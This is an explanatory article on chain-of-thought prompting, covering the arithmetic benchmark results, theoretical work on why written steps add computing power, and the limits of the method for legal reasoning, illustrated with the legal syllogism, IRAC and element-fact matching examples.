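# Chain-of-thought prompting and its limits in legal reasoning

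## What chain-of-thought prompting is, and what applying a legal rule involves

Chain-of-thought prompting gets a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, to write out intermediate steps before it answers. These steps are the chain of thought. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) at Google introduced the method in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* and first tried it on school arithmetic, where problems divide naturally into small calculations. The method also looks promising for law, because law schools train students to write their analysis in a fixed order of steps. But a step in a legal analysis often serves a different purpose from a step in arithmetic, and it can fail in a different way.

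### How a model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, the model computes how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. The software picks one (often the most probable, sometimes a random draw weighted by probability), adds it to the end of the text, and repeats the process with the longer text.

A language model does a roughly fixed amount of computation per token, so a long answer gets more computation than a short one. The model also takes what it has already written as input for what follows. If it has written "23 - 20 = 3", it can use the 3 in later steps, but if it must answer straight away, it has to do the subtraction internally.

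The prompt is the text the user supplies. Changing it does not change the model's parameters, which are the numbers set during training. A zero-shot prompt contains the question and sometimes an instruction, such as "Let's think step by step", but no solved examples. A few-shot prompt puts a few solved examples before the question, and the model tends to follow their pattern.

Wei and colleagues illustrate the difference with a question that asks how many apples a cafeteria has if it started with 23, used 20 to make lunch and then bought 6 more. The first prompt opens with a solved problem about tennis balls that gives only the question and the answer, 11. The model copies that format and immediately answers 27, which is wrong. This is direct answering, the usual comparison condition. The second prompt includes the working for the same tennis-ball problem: Roger started with 5 balls, 2 cans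 of 3 make 6 more, and 5 + 6 = 11. The model now writes that 23 - 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answers 9. Only the solved example differs between the two prompts. With the second, the model writes out the working first, so its final answer only has to copy the result of a one-digit sum.

Wei and colleagues wrote that a chain of thought suggests how the model might have reached its answer, but that fully describing the computations behind the answer remained an open question. Researchers use the term *faithfulness* for the degree to which a written chain reflects what actually led to the answer. A correct chain can still be unfaithful, much as a judge can write a sound opinion to support a result chosen for other reasons.

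### Prompted steps and trained reasoning

A reasoning model writes out its steps because it was trained to, rather than because a prompt asks for them. Developers usually train such a model by reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems, an automatic check scores the attempts, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more probable. For a mathematics problem, the score can be simply 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one. The trained model writes long chains of thought and often goes back to revise an earlier step. OpenAI released an early example, o1-preview, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. Some models also have a thinking mode, a setting that switches the trained reasoning on or off. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet also let users adjust how many tokens the model uses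 for reasoning.

People often use "chain of thought" for both prompted and trained reasoning, which makes results hard to compare. If an experimenter adds "Let's think step by step" to a prompt for an ordinary model, any change in accuracy comes from the prompt. If the experimenter compares an ordinary model with a reasoning model, the two may also differ in size, training data and much else, so the written steps are only one possible explanation for any difference in accuracy. Switching a thinking mode on and off in a single model is a better test of trained reasoning, but it doesn't show much about how a prompt would affect a model without that training.

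### Rules, facts and conclusions

The standard account of applying a legal rule is the legal syllogism. Jiang and Yang (2023), in *Legal Syllogism Prompting*, trace it to Aristotle's example: all men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is mortal. In the legal version, the first premise is the law, the second is the facts of the case, and the conclusion is the judgment.

COHUBICOL's *Legal reasoning and interpretation*, a reference page from a research project on law and computing, defines the legal syllogism more exactly. The first premise is a norm that attaches a legal effect to certain conditions. The second is a set of legally relevant facts, supported by evidence, that fulfil those conditions. The conclusion attributes the effect. On this account, the syllogism is a way to test whether a norm applies rather than a method for finding the answer, because somebody must first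 choose the norm and interpret the norm and the facts in light of each other. Nearly all the work goes into establishing the two premises, after which the conclusion follows trivially.

An invented rule shows what that work looks like. Suppose a housing code provides that a landlord owes a departing tenant double the deposit if:

1. the tenant gave the landlord written notice that the lease would end;
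2. the tenant gave the landlord a forwarding address in writing; and
3. the landlord did not return the deposit within thirty days after the tenant moved out.

Lawyers call each of these conditions an *element*. Because the rule joins them with "and", a tenant who meets only two of the three gets nothing. Many rules work this way. *IRAC in Detail* (2021), a handout from Mitchell Hamline, an American law school, uses the example of common-law burglary, which has four elements. The state must prove all four to convict, and the student is to analyse each one separately.

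Most real rules have exceptions as well as elements, and an exception can overturn a conclusion that follows from the elements alone. If the housing code adds "unless the tenant owes rent", then a tenant who meets all three elements but is a month behind on rent recovers nothing. COHUBICOL describes legal reasoning as defeasible for this reason, meaning that "if a then b" may hold for now but fail once more information comes in. In arithmetic, by contrast, no new information about the cafeteria can change the answer to 23 - 20.

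Applying a legal rule can also require working through the definitions of its terms. Columbia Law School's *Organizing a Legal Discussion* (2024) works through a memo on whether VARA, the US Visual Artists Rights Act, protects a sculpture of a tree built from upcycled shoes. The act covers only "works of visual art", which the statute defines to exclude "advertising and promotional material". The statute does not define "advertising" or "promotional", so courts have turned to dictionaries, and one court held that even non-commercial promotion takes a work outside the act. Whether the act protects the sculpture therefore depends on whether the sculpture promotes sustainability. The memo concludes that it probably does, and that the artist probably loses. A reader who stopped at "works of visual art" would have reached the opposite conclusion, since a sculpture seems an obvious example of one.

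Cross-references work in a similar way, except that the rule itself refers to another provision. If the deposit rule covers only "a lease described in section 4", and section 4 excludes leases shorter than six months, the rule does not apply to a tenant who rented for the summer, however well someone analyzes its three elements.

### IRAC

Law students in the United States learn to organize this reasoning with a scheme called IRAC, which stands for Issue, Rule, Application, Conclusion. Guha, Ho and colleagues (2022), a group of lawyers and computer scientists at Stanford, write that the lawyer first identifies the legal question the facts raise, then the rule that governs it. Next, the lawyer picks out the facts most relevant to the rule and determines how they affect the outcome, sometimes by comparing the case with earlier ones. Finally, the lawyer states the legal result.

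Their example is a company called BusinessMart, which sells most of its goods in Texas, has its headquarters in California and keeps a factory in Florida. The issue is where the company has its principal place of business. The rule comes from the Supreme Court's decision in *Hertz Corp. v. Friend*, which held that a corporation's principal place of business is the place from which its senior officers direct and control its activities. BusinessMart's chief executive and board work in California, so the answer is California. The Texas sales and the Florida factory are irrelevant under this rule, though someone who didn't know it might well think the sales decisive.

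One pass through IRAC is usually too coarse for a rule with several elements. In *IRAC Cheat Sheet*, Sonbol (2021) tells students to list the elements first and then write a separate IRAC for each, with its own definitions and exceptions. Sonbol's formula for each application ties particular facts to one legal phrase: a legal conclusion, then "because", then facts, and where necessary an explanation of what the facts imply. For example, a basketball or football player in a photograph is "not readily identifiable" because the picture shows only his back and the last digit of his number, and three teammates with the same skin tone also have numbers ending in zero. Researchers have since built prompts for language models on IRAC, and whether those prompts help depends a good deal on the facts and explanation the model gives for each conclusion.

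### Matching facts to elements

Rule-to-fact alignment means matching each relevant fact to the element it satisfies or defeats. It is easy to underrate because the result looks obvious once it is done well. The encyclopedia article *Legal Reasoning* points out that somebody has selected the legal facts of a case and classified them in legal categories, so they are not raw data.

Take the deposit rule again, without the exception or the cross-reference. On 1 March Maria sends her landlord a letter saying that she will leave at the end of April. The letter does not mention where she is going. On 30 April she moves out, telephones the landlord and tells him her new address. On 15 June he still has the deposit. Here is an analysis of her claim:

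> Maria gave the landlord written notice on 1 March that she was leaving, and he had her forwarding address by 30 April. On 15 June, forty-six days after she moved out, he had still not returned the deposit. He therefore owes her double the deposit.

The conclusion is false, even though every sentence before it is true. The second element requires a forwarding address *in writing*, and Maria gave hers by telephone. The mistake is to count the letter, which belongs to the first element, towards the second element's writing requirement.

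| Element | Fact that belongs to it | Fact that the analysis used | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written notice that the lease would end | Letter of 1 March | Letter of 1 March | Yes |
| Forwarding address in writing | Telephone call of 30 April | Telephone call, plus the letter | No |
| Deposit not returned within thirty days | Landlord still had it on 15 June | Landlord still had it on 15 June | Yes |

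*LexAgentHallu* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of the errors that AI systems make on legal tasks, calls this an "Element–Fact Mismatch" and lists it separately from misstating an element, inventing a fact, dropping a fact and overlooking an exception. The distinction is useful because the analysis of Maria's claim invents nothing and leaves out no event. Someone who checked each sentence of the analysis against the file would find no error.

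A solver can make the same kind of mistake in an arithmetic word problem by correctly adding two numbers that should not be added. But many arithmetic errors produce a false line, such as 23 - 20 = 4, that anyone can spot without reading the rest. To catch the error about Maria's address, the reader has to compare the exact wording of the second element with the telephone call and ask whether the call alone satisfies every part of it.

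Jiang and Yang give an example from the language model GPT-3. In a Chinese criminal case, A kicked B to the ground after an argument and then used coercion to take B's phone, worth 840 yuan. Asked to think step by step, GPT-3 wrote that A kicked B to the ground and that A took B's phone, and concluded that A was guilty of theft and assault. The right answer was robbery. Both steps are true, but the model treated the force and the taking as separate crimes, whereas robbery combines them. The second step also omits the word "coercion", which connects the force to the taking.

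### Terms that no calculation settles

Maria's claim has a definite answer because a telephone call is plainly not writing. Now suppose that she left a voicemail, and the landlord's phone automatically turned it into text, which he read. The facts are all known, and it is clear which element they belong to, but it is unclear whether giving her address "in writing" includes leaving a voicemail that is turned into text.

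The classic discussion of this problem is *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958), in which the English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagined a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly forbids a car, but it is unclear whether it forbids bicycles, roller skates, a toy car or an aeroplane. Hart argued that a general word has a core of settled meaning and around it a "penumbra" of debatable cases, which resemble the standard case in some respects and differ from it in others. Legal philosophers call this feature of general words *open texture*, a term Hart took from the philosopher Friedrich Waismann. In the penumbra, somebody has to decide whether the word covers the case. They cannot decide this by deduction, because the syllogism only starts once the toy car has been classed as a vehicle or not. Hart did not think such decisions were arbitrary,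 since an argument for one reading can be sound without being logically conclusive.

Hart thought the core of clear cases was large. Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, points out that Hart meant the example mainly as a reply to the American legal realists, who in Hart's view had spent so long on difficult appeals that they overestimated how uncertain law is in everyday use. The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller doubted that words alone could fix even the core. He imagined some patriots who want to mount a military truck, in perfect working order, on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle in ordinary speech, but it is far from clear that the rule should keep it out, and Fuller thought nobody could tell without asking what the rule was for.

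A real case of this kind is *Garner v Burr*, an English case from 1951 described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Law and Language*. A statute made it an offence to use a vehicle on a road without pneumatic tyres. Lawrence Burr fitted iron wheels to a chicken coop and pulled it down the road behind a tractor. The magistrates acquitted him, apparently because a chicken coop is not a vehicle. The appeal court reversed the acquittal. The Lord Chief Justice accepted that the dictionary defines a vehicle mainly as something that carries people or goods, and that the magistrates had not found that the coop was carrying anything. But the rules existed partly to protect road surfaces, and iron wheels damage roads whatever is mounted on them.

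The two courts seem to have differed over how much weight to give the statute's purpose against the principle that criminal laws should be read narrowly. Writing more steps can expose such a conflict, as a good legal analysis would, but it cannot compute the answer the way one computes 3 + 6. The conflict also complicates testing, because the answer key for the chicken coop records what one court decided, while the key for Maria's telephone call records what the rule requires. A model that adopted the reading the magistrates apparently found persuasive would be marked wrong.

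## School arithmetic: how written steps raise accuracy

Wei and colleagues tested chain-of-thought prompting mainly on school word problems, which are easy for most people but were still hard for language models in 2022. Direct answering did worst on GSM8K, which has 1,319 test problems. In one of them, Josh buys a house for $80,000 and spends $50,000 on repairs, which increase its value by 150%, and the model has to work out his profit. PaLM 540B, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, got 17.9% of GSM8K right by answering directly and 56.9% by writing out the steps first. The previous best score was 55%, from a version of GPT-3 with extra training on such problems and a second model to check its solutions.

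### The experiment

Both prompts contained the same eight solved problems. In the direct prompt, each solution was just a number. For the other prompt, one of the researchers wrote a few sentences of working before each number. The researchers did not tune the wording, and they reused the eight examples for every benchmark except AQuA, a multiple-choice set that had four examples of its own. They tested five families of models, some in several sizes: GPT-3 and Codex from OpenAI, and LaMDA, PaLM and UL2 from Google. None of the models received extra training.

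The table gives the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K and on SingleOp, a set of problems that take only one operation.

| Model | GSM8K, direct | GSM8K, with steps | SingleOp, direct | SingleOp, with steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA 8B | 3.2 | 1.6 | 8.0 | 7.0 |
| PaLM 8B | 4.9 | 4.1 | 41.8 | 46.6 |
| UL2 20B | 4.1 | 4.4 | 24.9 | 27.2 |
| PaLM 62B | 9.6 | 29.9 | 87.9 | 85.6 |
| LaMDA 137B | 6.5 | 14.3 | 73.2 | 76.2 |
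| GPT-3 175B | 15.6 | 46.9 | 90.9 | 88.8 |
| Codex | 19.7 | 63.1 | 93.1 | 91.8 |
| PaLM 540B | 17.9 | 56.9 | 94.1 | 94.1 |

The smallest models did slightly worse on GSM8K when they wrote out steps than when they didn't. Their steps were fluent but made no sense, and sometimes never reached an answer. Larger models did better partly because they misread fewer questions. When asked how many 6-inch pieces Tracy could cut from a 4-foot wire, PaLM 62B multiplied 4 by 6 and answered 24. PaLM 540B first converted the wire's length to 48 inches and got 8.

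On SingleOp, the large models gained nothing or lost a point or two. That makes sense, because a chain for a one-step problem contains only the calculation needed to answer directly, and the models were already above 90%, with little room to improve. On MultiArith, whose problems take several steps, PaLM 540B rose from 42.2% to 94.7%.

The cafeteria problem from the previous section shows how the extra steps help. To answer immediately, a model has to find 23, 20 and 6 in the question, work out that "used" means subtract and "bought" means add, do both operations, and produce the result as its next token. With a chain of thought, it can do these things one at a time. The words in the chain also help, because the phrase about lunch comes right before the subtraction it describes.

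### What the ablations rule out

There are other possible explanations for the gain. Maybe the model only needed to write down an equation, or needed more tokens to compute with, or needed the examples to remind it of relevant knowledge. Wei and colleagues tested these with ablations, experiments that keep one part of a method and remove the rest. These are the scores for LaMDA 137B on GSM8K and on MAWPS, a collection of mostly easier problems that includes SingleOp and MultiArith:

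| What the model writes | GSM8K | MAWPS |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 6.5 | 43.2 |
| Equation, then answer | 5.4 | 50.1 |
| Row of dots, then answer | 6.4 | 41.3 |
| Answer, then reasoning | 6.1 | 43.6 |
| Reasoning, then answer | 14.3 | 57.9 |

In the equation-only version, the model wrote an equation such as "23 - 20 + 6" for the cafeteria problem, then the answer. This gave about half of the full gain on MAWPS but none on GSM8K, where the hard part is turning the story into an equation. In one GSM8K problem, Mike scores 4 points in the first 20 minutes of a ping-pong game and 25% more in the second 20 minutes. LaMDA wrote "(4 + 20 * 0.25) = 6", which takes 25% of the minutes instead of the points. The expression happens to equal 9, the right answer, but the model also miscalculated it. When it wrote its steps in sentences, it said that Mike scored 4 × 1.25 = 5 points in the second 20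 minutes and 9 in total.

The row of dots gave the model extra tokens without content. Accuracy stayed at the level of direct answering, so more computation alone did not explain the gain in these models. However, the number of dots matched the number of characters in the equation, and a full chain of thought is usually longer, so the dots usually provided less extra computation than a chain of thought would.

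When the examples in the prompt gave the reasoning after the answer, the model did no better than when it answered directly. These examples contained the same explanations as the normal version, so the two should have been about equally accurate if the explanations worked only by helping the model recall relevant knowledge. The benefit seems to depend on the model writing out its reasoning before it answers.

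The exact style of the written steps mattered less. LaMDA 137B scored 15.5% and 17.6% with solutions that two other team members wrote for the same eight problems.

### What the right and wrong chains looked like

Wei and colleagues also read 50 of LaMDA 137B's chains that ended in a correct GSM8K answer and 50 that ended in a wrong one. Nearly all of the chains with correct answers were logically sound. In the main text they report that two reached the right answer by luck, but in the appendix they report only one. In the appendix example, a third of 36 penguins go swimming, another third go inside to eat, and the task is to find how many are left. The model calculated that each group has 12 penguins and answered 12. It never calculated the number left, which is also 12.

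Of the 50 wrong chains, 4 contained only a calculation error, 8 had a wrong number in an otherwise sound argument, and 11 lacked one step. The other 27 needed substantial rewriting, almost always because the model had misunderstood the question. Calculation errors were a fairly small part of the problem. When the researchers passed each model's equations to an external calculator, LaMDA's score on GSM8K rose only from 14.3% to 17.8%, and PaLM 540B's from 56.9% to 58.6%.

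Of the chains discussed here, those with a wrong number most resemble the error in Maria's deposit claim. In one problem, Jill earns $20 an hour as a teacher and $30 an hour as a cheerleading coach. She works 50 weeks a year, teaching 35 hours a week and coaching 15. To find her yearly coaching hours, LaMDA multiplied 15 by 30 instead of by 50. The multiplication is correct (15 × 30 = 450), and the 30 comes from the question, but it is her hourly coaching pay, not the number of weeks.

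A correct answer was good evidence of a sound chain of thought partly because these problems ask for a number, which is hard to get right by chance. Many legal tests use multiple-choice or yes-or-no questions, and Wei and colleagues warn that a model is much more likely to answer these correctly through faulty reasoning.

### "Let's think step by step"

The eight examples turned out to be unnecessary. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) used no solved examples. They started the model's answer with "Let's think step by step" and let the model continue. They then fed the question and the model's working back to it, followed by "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", and took the number that came next as the answer.

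Adding one sentence that got the model to write steps had a large effect on a 2022 version of GPT-3. Its MultiArith score rose from 17.7% to 78.7%, and its GSM8K score went from 10.4% to 40.7%. The sentence helped more than eight examples without working did, which reached only 33.8% and 15.6%. Eight worked examples did better still, at 93.0% and 48.7%. Like the worked examples, the sentence did not clearly help on two sets of easy problems that need no multi-step calculation.

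Kojima and colleagues tried sixteen opening phrases on MultiArith, and "Let's think step by step" gave the highest accuracy. Accuracy was 57.5% with "Let's think", 15.5% with "Abrakadabra!", and 18.8% with "Don't think. Just feel.", which was about the same as with no phrase at all. So to raise accuracy, the phrase has to prompt the model to write out reasoning, and even among phrases that do, the wording can matter a lot.

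The method had its own failures. The model sometimes only restated the question, or reached the right answer but then kept writing and changed it to a wrong one.

### Taking a vote

A single chain can go wrong at any step, and a model that always picks the most probable token gives only one chain per question. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) had the model pick tokens with some randomness, so that the same prompt produced different chains. They sampled 40 chains per question, ignored the reasoning, and took the most common final answer, a method they call self-consistency.

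Taking a majority vote over several sampled chains of thought raised PaLM 540B's accuracy on GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4% and Codex's from 60.1% to 78.0%. Weak models gained less, with UL2 rising from 4.1% to 7.3%. Weighting each vote by the probability the model assigned to its chain did not help. PaLM assigned similar probabilities to all its chains, right or wrong, so agreement between chains was a better sign of a correct answer.

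The method assumes that sound solutions agree, while errors can arise in many ways and tend to lead to different numbers. If 40% of the chains for the cafeteria problem give the answer 9 and the rest are spread over 3, 27, 29 and 49, then 9 wins even without a majority.

This advantage disappears for a yes-or-no question. If 40% of the chains correctly answer "no", the other 60% all answer "yes", and the vote will usually produce the wrong answer. Voting also cannot fix a misreading that most of the chains share. It requires short answers that can be compared, which is why Wang and colleagues limit the method to problems with a fixed set of possible answers. Applying it to legal memos would first require a way to decide whether two memos agree.

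### Why extra tokens add computing power

These experiments show that written steps help, but not why. A theoretical explanation starts from the transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all large language models. A transformer runs the text through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer updates a list of numbers for every token, using information from that token and the ones before it, and handles all the tokens in parallel. A longer question therefore gets more parallel computation, but the number of operations the network can carry out *one after another* before it produces the next token depends on the fixed number of layers.

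Some problems need many operations in sequence. One example is finding where the first of five cups in a row ends up after a long list of shuffles, each of which rearranges the cups. One can combine the shuffles in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, which takes about ten rounds for a list of 1,000. But this method takes more rounds for longer lists, and a model has a fixed number of layers. Complexity theorists widely believe, though nobody has proved, that no fixed number of rounds is enough for lists of every length.

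Written steps get around the limit because a model that writes down the order of the cups after each shuffle only has to apply one shuffle at a time. In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on a problem of this kind. The transformers needed only a few layers when they wrote out steps, but many layers when they didn't, and some failed even then. Li and colleagues also proved that with T written steps, a transformer of fixed depth can compute anything that a circuit of T logic gates can.

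There is a similar result for arithmetic itself. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, studied expressions such as 2 × (3 + 1) - 5. The written steps do one operation at a time and copy the rest:

> 2 × (3 + 1) - 5 = 2 × 4 - 5 = 8 - 5 = 3

The proof uses two classes of problems. TC⁰ contains the problems that fixed-depth circuits of AND, OR, NOT and majority gates can solve with a number of gates that grows at most polynomially with the length of the input. A majority gate outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. NC¹ contains the problems that circuits of two-input gates can solve with a depth that grows at most logarithmically with the length of the input.

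Earlier work had shown that a transformer that answers directly stays within TC⁰. Feng and colleagues showed that evaluating arithmetic expressions is at least as hard as anything in NC¹. So if TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, a transformer with a fixed number of layers must fail on some expressions when it answers directly, unless its width grows faster than any polynomial in the expression's length. With written steps, five layers and a fixed width are enough for expressions of any length. The proof uses arithmetic modulo a prime, so every number fits in a single token.

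How much the steps add depends on how many there are. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, let the number of steps grow with the length of the input, n:

- With about log n steps (roughly ten for a thousand-token input), the model gains little or nothing. They could not find a concrete reasoning problem where so few steps would help.
- With a number of steps proportional to n, the model can keep track of a changing state, as in the cups problem.
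- With a polynomial number of steps, such as n² or n³, it can solve exactly the problems in P, those that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

In the proof, the transformer imitates a Turing machine, a simple abstract computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Each token the transformer writes records one step of the machine, so the chain of thought serves as the machine's memory. To read the tape, the transformer adds up all the earlier movements to get the machine's current position, finds the last time the machine was there, and looks up what it wrote.

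The theory also fits the failure of the dots, which take up space but do not record intermediate results. According to *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (2025), such blank tokens let a transformer do more work in parallel, but no more work in sequence. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025) proves that a transformer of fixed depth with polynomially many blank tokens can solve exactly the problems in TC⁰. If the usual conjectures hold, written steps allow it to solve problems outside that class.

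Some newer models do benefit from the extra parallel work that dots allow. In *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026), filler tokens raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy on small systems of equations from 31% to 61%. The model's internal activity looked more like its usual direct answering spread over extra positions than like a written derivation. So the 2022 null result holds for the models of that time but not for language models in general.

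### What the theorems assume

Most of the claims that direct answering cannot solve these problems depend on unproved conjectures. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) points out that nobody knows whether TC⁰ is smaller than P. If the two were equal, the argument that written steps are necessary would fail. The result is firmer for transformers that store each number with a fixed number of bits, which need written steps even to take a majority vote over a long input and can do so with enough of them.

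The proofs also describe idealized transformers. Merrill and Sabharwal allow numerical precision to grow slowly with the length of the text. For the positive results, they assume a form of attention (the mechanism by which a token draws on earlier ones) that gives equal weight to some tokens and none to the rest. They also slightly change how the network rescales its numbers between layers. Real models spread attention more smoothly. Kolaitis and Sengupta list a later proof that covers this smoother kind, but it allows an unlimited number of steps.

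A bigger problem with applying the theory to GSM8K is that the impossibility results concern inputs of growing length. The cafeteria problem needs only two operations, and a model with dozens of layers should have more than enough depth for that. Brauer and colleagues found direct evidence of this. One of their questions asks for 3da - 79, given that ab = 51 and da = 2ab - 21. The intermediate values are 102, 81 and 243, and the answer is 164. When DeepSeek V3 answered such questions with no steps and no dots, the intermediate values appeared one after another in successive layers. It got only 31% right, but a short chain of operations can evidently fit into a single pass. Limited depth is therefore probably not the only reason the models of 2022 failed at short word problems. They may not have learned to do several operations reliably without writing them down.

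### Why a model may still write the wrong steps

The theorems prove that suitable parameters exist, but not that training will find them or that a given prompt will make a model use them. Feng and colleagues explicitly leave open how a prompt triggers the steps. *The Surprising Expressivity of a Single Neuron with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought* (2026) proves that even a single artificial neuron can compute an enormous range of functions if it may take polynomially many steps, so the existence of suitable parameters is weak evidence that a model can do legal work in practice.

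Training on good steps works well when somebody can supply them. Feng and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on a million worked solutions per task. Transformers with three layers reached nearly perfect accuracy, while those trained only on the answers mostly stayed below 60%, even with more layers. Accuracy on arithmetic stayed above 95% even when 30% of the training examples had a missing step and a corrupted token.

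Other tasks remain hard even with written steps. In *The Kinetics of Reasoning* (2025), training on such steps sped up learning but was not enough for more complex tasks, such as finding the items that two lists have in common. Training for reasoning models often rewards only the final answer. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason, but Only With the Right Data* (2026) proves its title's claim for a problem that involves following links through a graph.

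The proofs about arithmetic also start from an expression that is already written. In a word problem the model has to write the expression itself, and most of LaMDA's errors occurred at that step. Extra sequential computation does not help if that expression is wrong. Once LaMDA had multiplied Jill's weekly hours by her pay, every later step carried the mistake forward. In Maria's case the equivalent step is deciding which element the telephone call belongs to, and the proofs have no bearing on whether a model will decide that correctly.

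### Arithmetic benchmarks in 2026

School arithmetic is no longer a useful test of the best models. Codex scored 100% on MultiArith in 2022 with Wang and colleagues' voting method, and by 2026 the leading models get nearly all of GSM8K right. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) places models from different years on a common scale of mathematical ability. A 2023 version of GPT-4 scores -1.85; GPT-4o, from May 2024, scores -1.40; and Qwen3.5, an open model from the first half of 2026, scores above 1.5.

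To repeat Wei and colleagues' comparison on a reasoning model, researchers have to turn off its trained reasoning. Brauer and colleagues did this with Kimi K2.5 by inserting an empty reasoning section before the answer. The model then solved only 31% of their small systems of equations, and 46% when they also put filler tokens before the answer.

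## Commonsense questions and the law school admission test: where the gains shrink

Wei and colleagues also tested chain-of-thought prompting on questions that call for everyday knowledge, where the gains were less consistent than in arithmetic. One question in the CSQA benchmark is where Sammy might go if he wanted to be where the people were, and the choices are a race track, populated areas, a desert, an apartment and a roadblock. StrategyQA has yes-or-no questions that require combining facts, such as whether a pear would sink in water. A third benchmark requires the model to give a date, and a fourth requires it to judge whether a sentence about sport is plausible. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

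| Questions | GPT-3 175B, direct | GPT-3 175B, with steps | Codex, direct | Codex, with steps | PaLM 540B, direct | PaLM 540B, with steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSQA | 79.5 | 73.5 | 82.3 | 77.9 | 78.1 | 79.9 |
| StrategyQA | 65.9 | 65.4 | 67.1 | 73.2 | 68.6 | 77.8 |
| Dates | 43.8 | 52.1 | 49.0 | 64.8 | 49.0 | 65.3 |
| Sports | 69.6 | 82.4 | 71.7 | 98.5 | 80.5 | 95.4 |

Steps helped all three models on dates and sports. On CSQA they made GPT-3 and Codex worse and barely helped PaLM.

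The solved examples in the prompts suggest why. In one date question, a concert planned for 1 June 1943 has been delayed by a day, to today, and the model has to give the date ten days ago. The chain first establishes that today is 2 June, then counts back to 23 May. Another example asks whether the sentence "Joao Moutinho caught the screen pass in the NFC championship" is plausible. The first steps in its chain are that Moutinho plays soccer and that the NFC championship is part of American football, and it follows that the sentence is implausible. In both chains, the last step depends on the earlier ones. The chain for Sammy's question is that the answer must be a place with a lot of people, and that populated areas are the only such place on the list, which just repeats the question and picks the obvious option.

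Wei and colleagues' rule of thumb was that chain-of-thought prompting helps most when the task is hard and takes several steps, the model is large, and larger models do little better than smaller ones without it. CSQA does not meet the last condition, because PaLM's score with direct answers rose from 19.8% to 65.4% to 78.1% as the model grew from 8 to 62 to 540 billion parameters.

### A survey of 110 papers

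Two years later, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) checked how far this pattern holds in *To CoT or Not to CoT?*. They started with 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences on machine learning and language processing, kept the 516 that mentioned chain of thought at least twice, and found 110 that compared it with direct answering on the same model and dataset. Those papers reported 1,218 comparisons on 264 datasets. Where a paper tried several prompts, they used the best chain-of-thought prompt and the best direct-answer prompt. They excluded models trained specially on chains of thought, methods that call the model several times (such as voting), and methods that use outside tools.

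Chain-of-thought prompting raised accuracy by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks (such as sorting words or tracking a coin through several flips), 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On everything else, average accuracy was 56.8% with a chain and 56.1% without. Sprague and colleagues don't count that difference as a success for chains, because a chain uses more computation than a direct answer. A fair test would let the direct method use as much computation, for example by combining the answers to several prompts.

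Some of the exceptions did involve calculation or logic. The largest was BIG-Bench Hard, a mixed collection of tasks that includes counting steps on a walk. Another requires the model to judge two unrelated moral scenarios and give one letter that encodes both verdicts. A set of civil procedure questions, covered in a later section, was also an exception.

A survey like this depends on what other researchers chose to test, so Sprague and colleagues also ran 14 models on 20 datasets. The models ranged from the small Llama 2 7B to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which were among the best in mid-2024. These are the average scores without solved examples:

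| Type of question | Direct | With steps |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 22.6 | 50.2 |
| Symbolic | 45.2 | 56.1 |
| Knowledge | 73.3 | 77.5 |
| Soft reasoning | 58.3 | 60.3 |
| Commonsense | 74.8 | 75.7 |

"Soft reasoning" is their name for questions in ordinary language that take more than a simple inference. Most legal questions would fit that description.

Results on the two commonsense datasets from 2022 were much the same as before. With chain-of-thought prompting, the average on CSQA fell from 79.2% to 77.9%, and nine of the fourteen models did worse. The average on StrategyQA rose from 68.7% to 73.0%, which is unsurprising because its questions were designed to reward breaking them into parts. In the three categories with the weakest gains, the gain was statistically significant for 59 of the 182 model-dataset pairs, and 26 of those 59 involved MMLU or its harder successor, MMLU Pro.

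### The equals sign

MMLU is a large multiple-choice test that covers many school, university and professional subjects. To find out which questions a chain helped with, Sprague and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the words in each question and in the model's chain. Using the classifier, they found that checking whether the question or the chain contained an equals sign worked just as well.

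About a tenth of MMLU questions met this criterion, and they accounted for 1.8 of the 1.9 points that Llama 3.1 70B gained from writing a chain. Business does not sound mathematical, but it was among the MMLU Pro subjects where a chain helped most, because many business questions require a calculation.

The share of the MMLU gain that came from questions with an equals sign ranged from 10% for Llama 2 7B to 100% for Qwen 2 7B. For GPT-4o it was 58%, and a chain raised that model's accuracy by about 23 points on questions with an equals sign and about 2 points on the rest. That difference is large, but Sprague and colleagues exaggerate when they say at one point that chains help only with mathematics. The equals sign is also of limited practical use, since it may appear only after the model has written its chain.

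### Planning and execution

To explain why a chain helps so much more with equations, Sprague and colleagues split the work on a problem into two stages. *Planning* means picking out the quantities or facts and stating how they are related. *Execution* means deriving the answer from that statement. Suppose Courtney counts 48 people at an event, and Kelly says that this overstates the true number by 20%. Planning produces the equation, in which the true number times 1.2 equals 48. Execution divides 48 by 1.2 to get 40.

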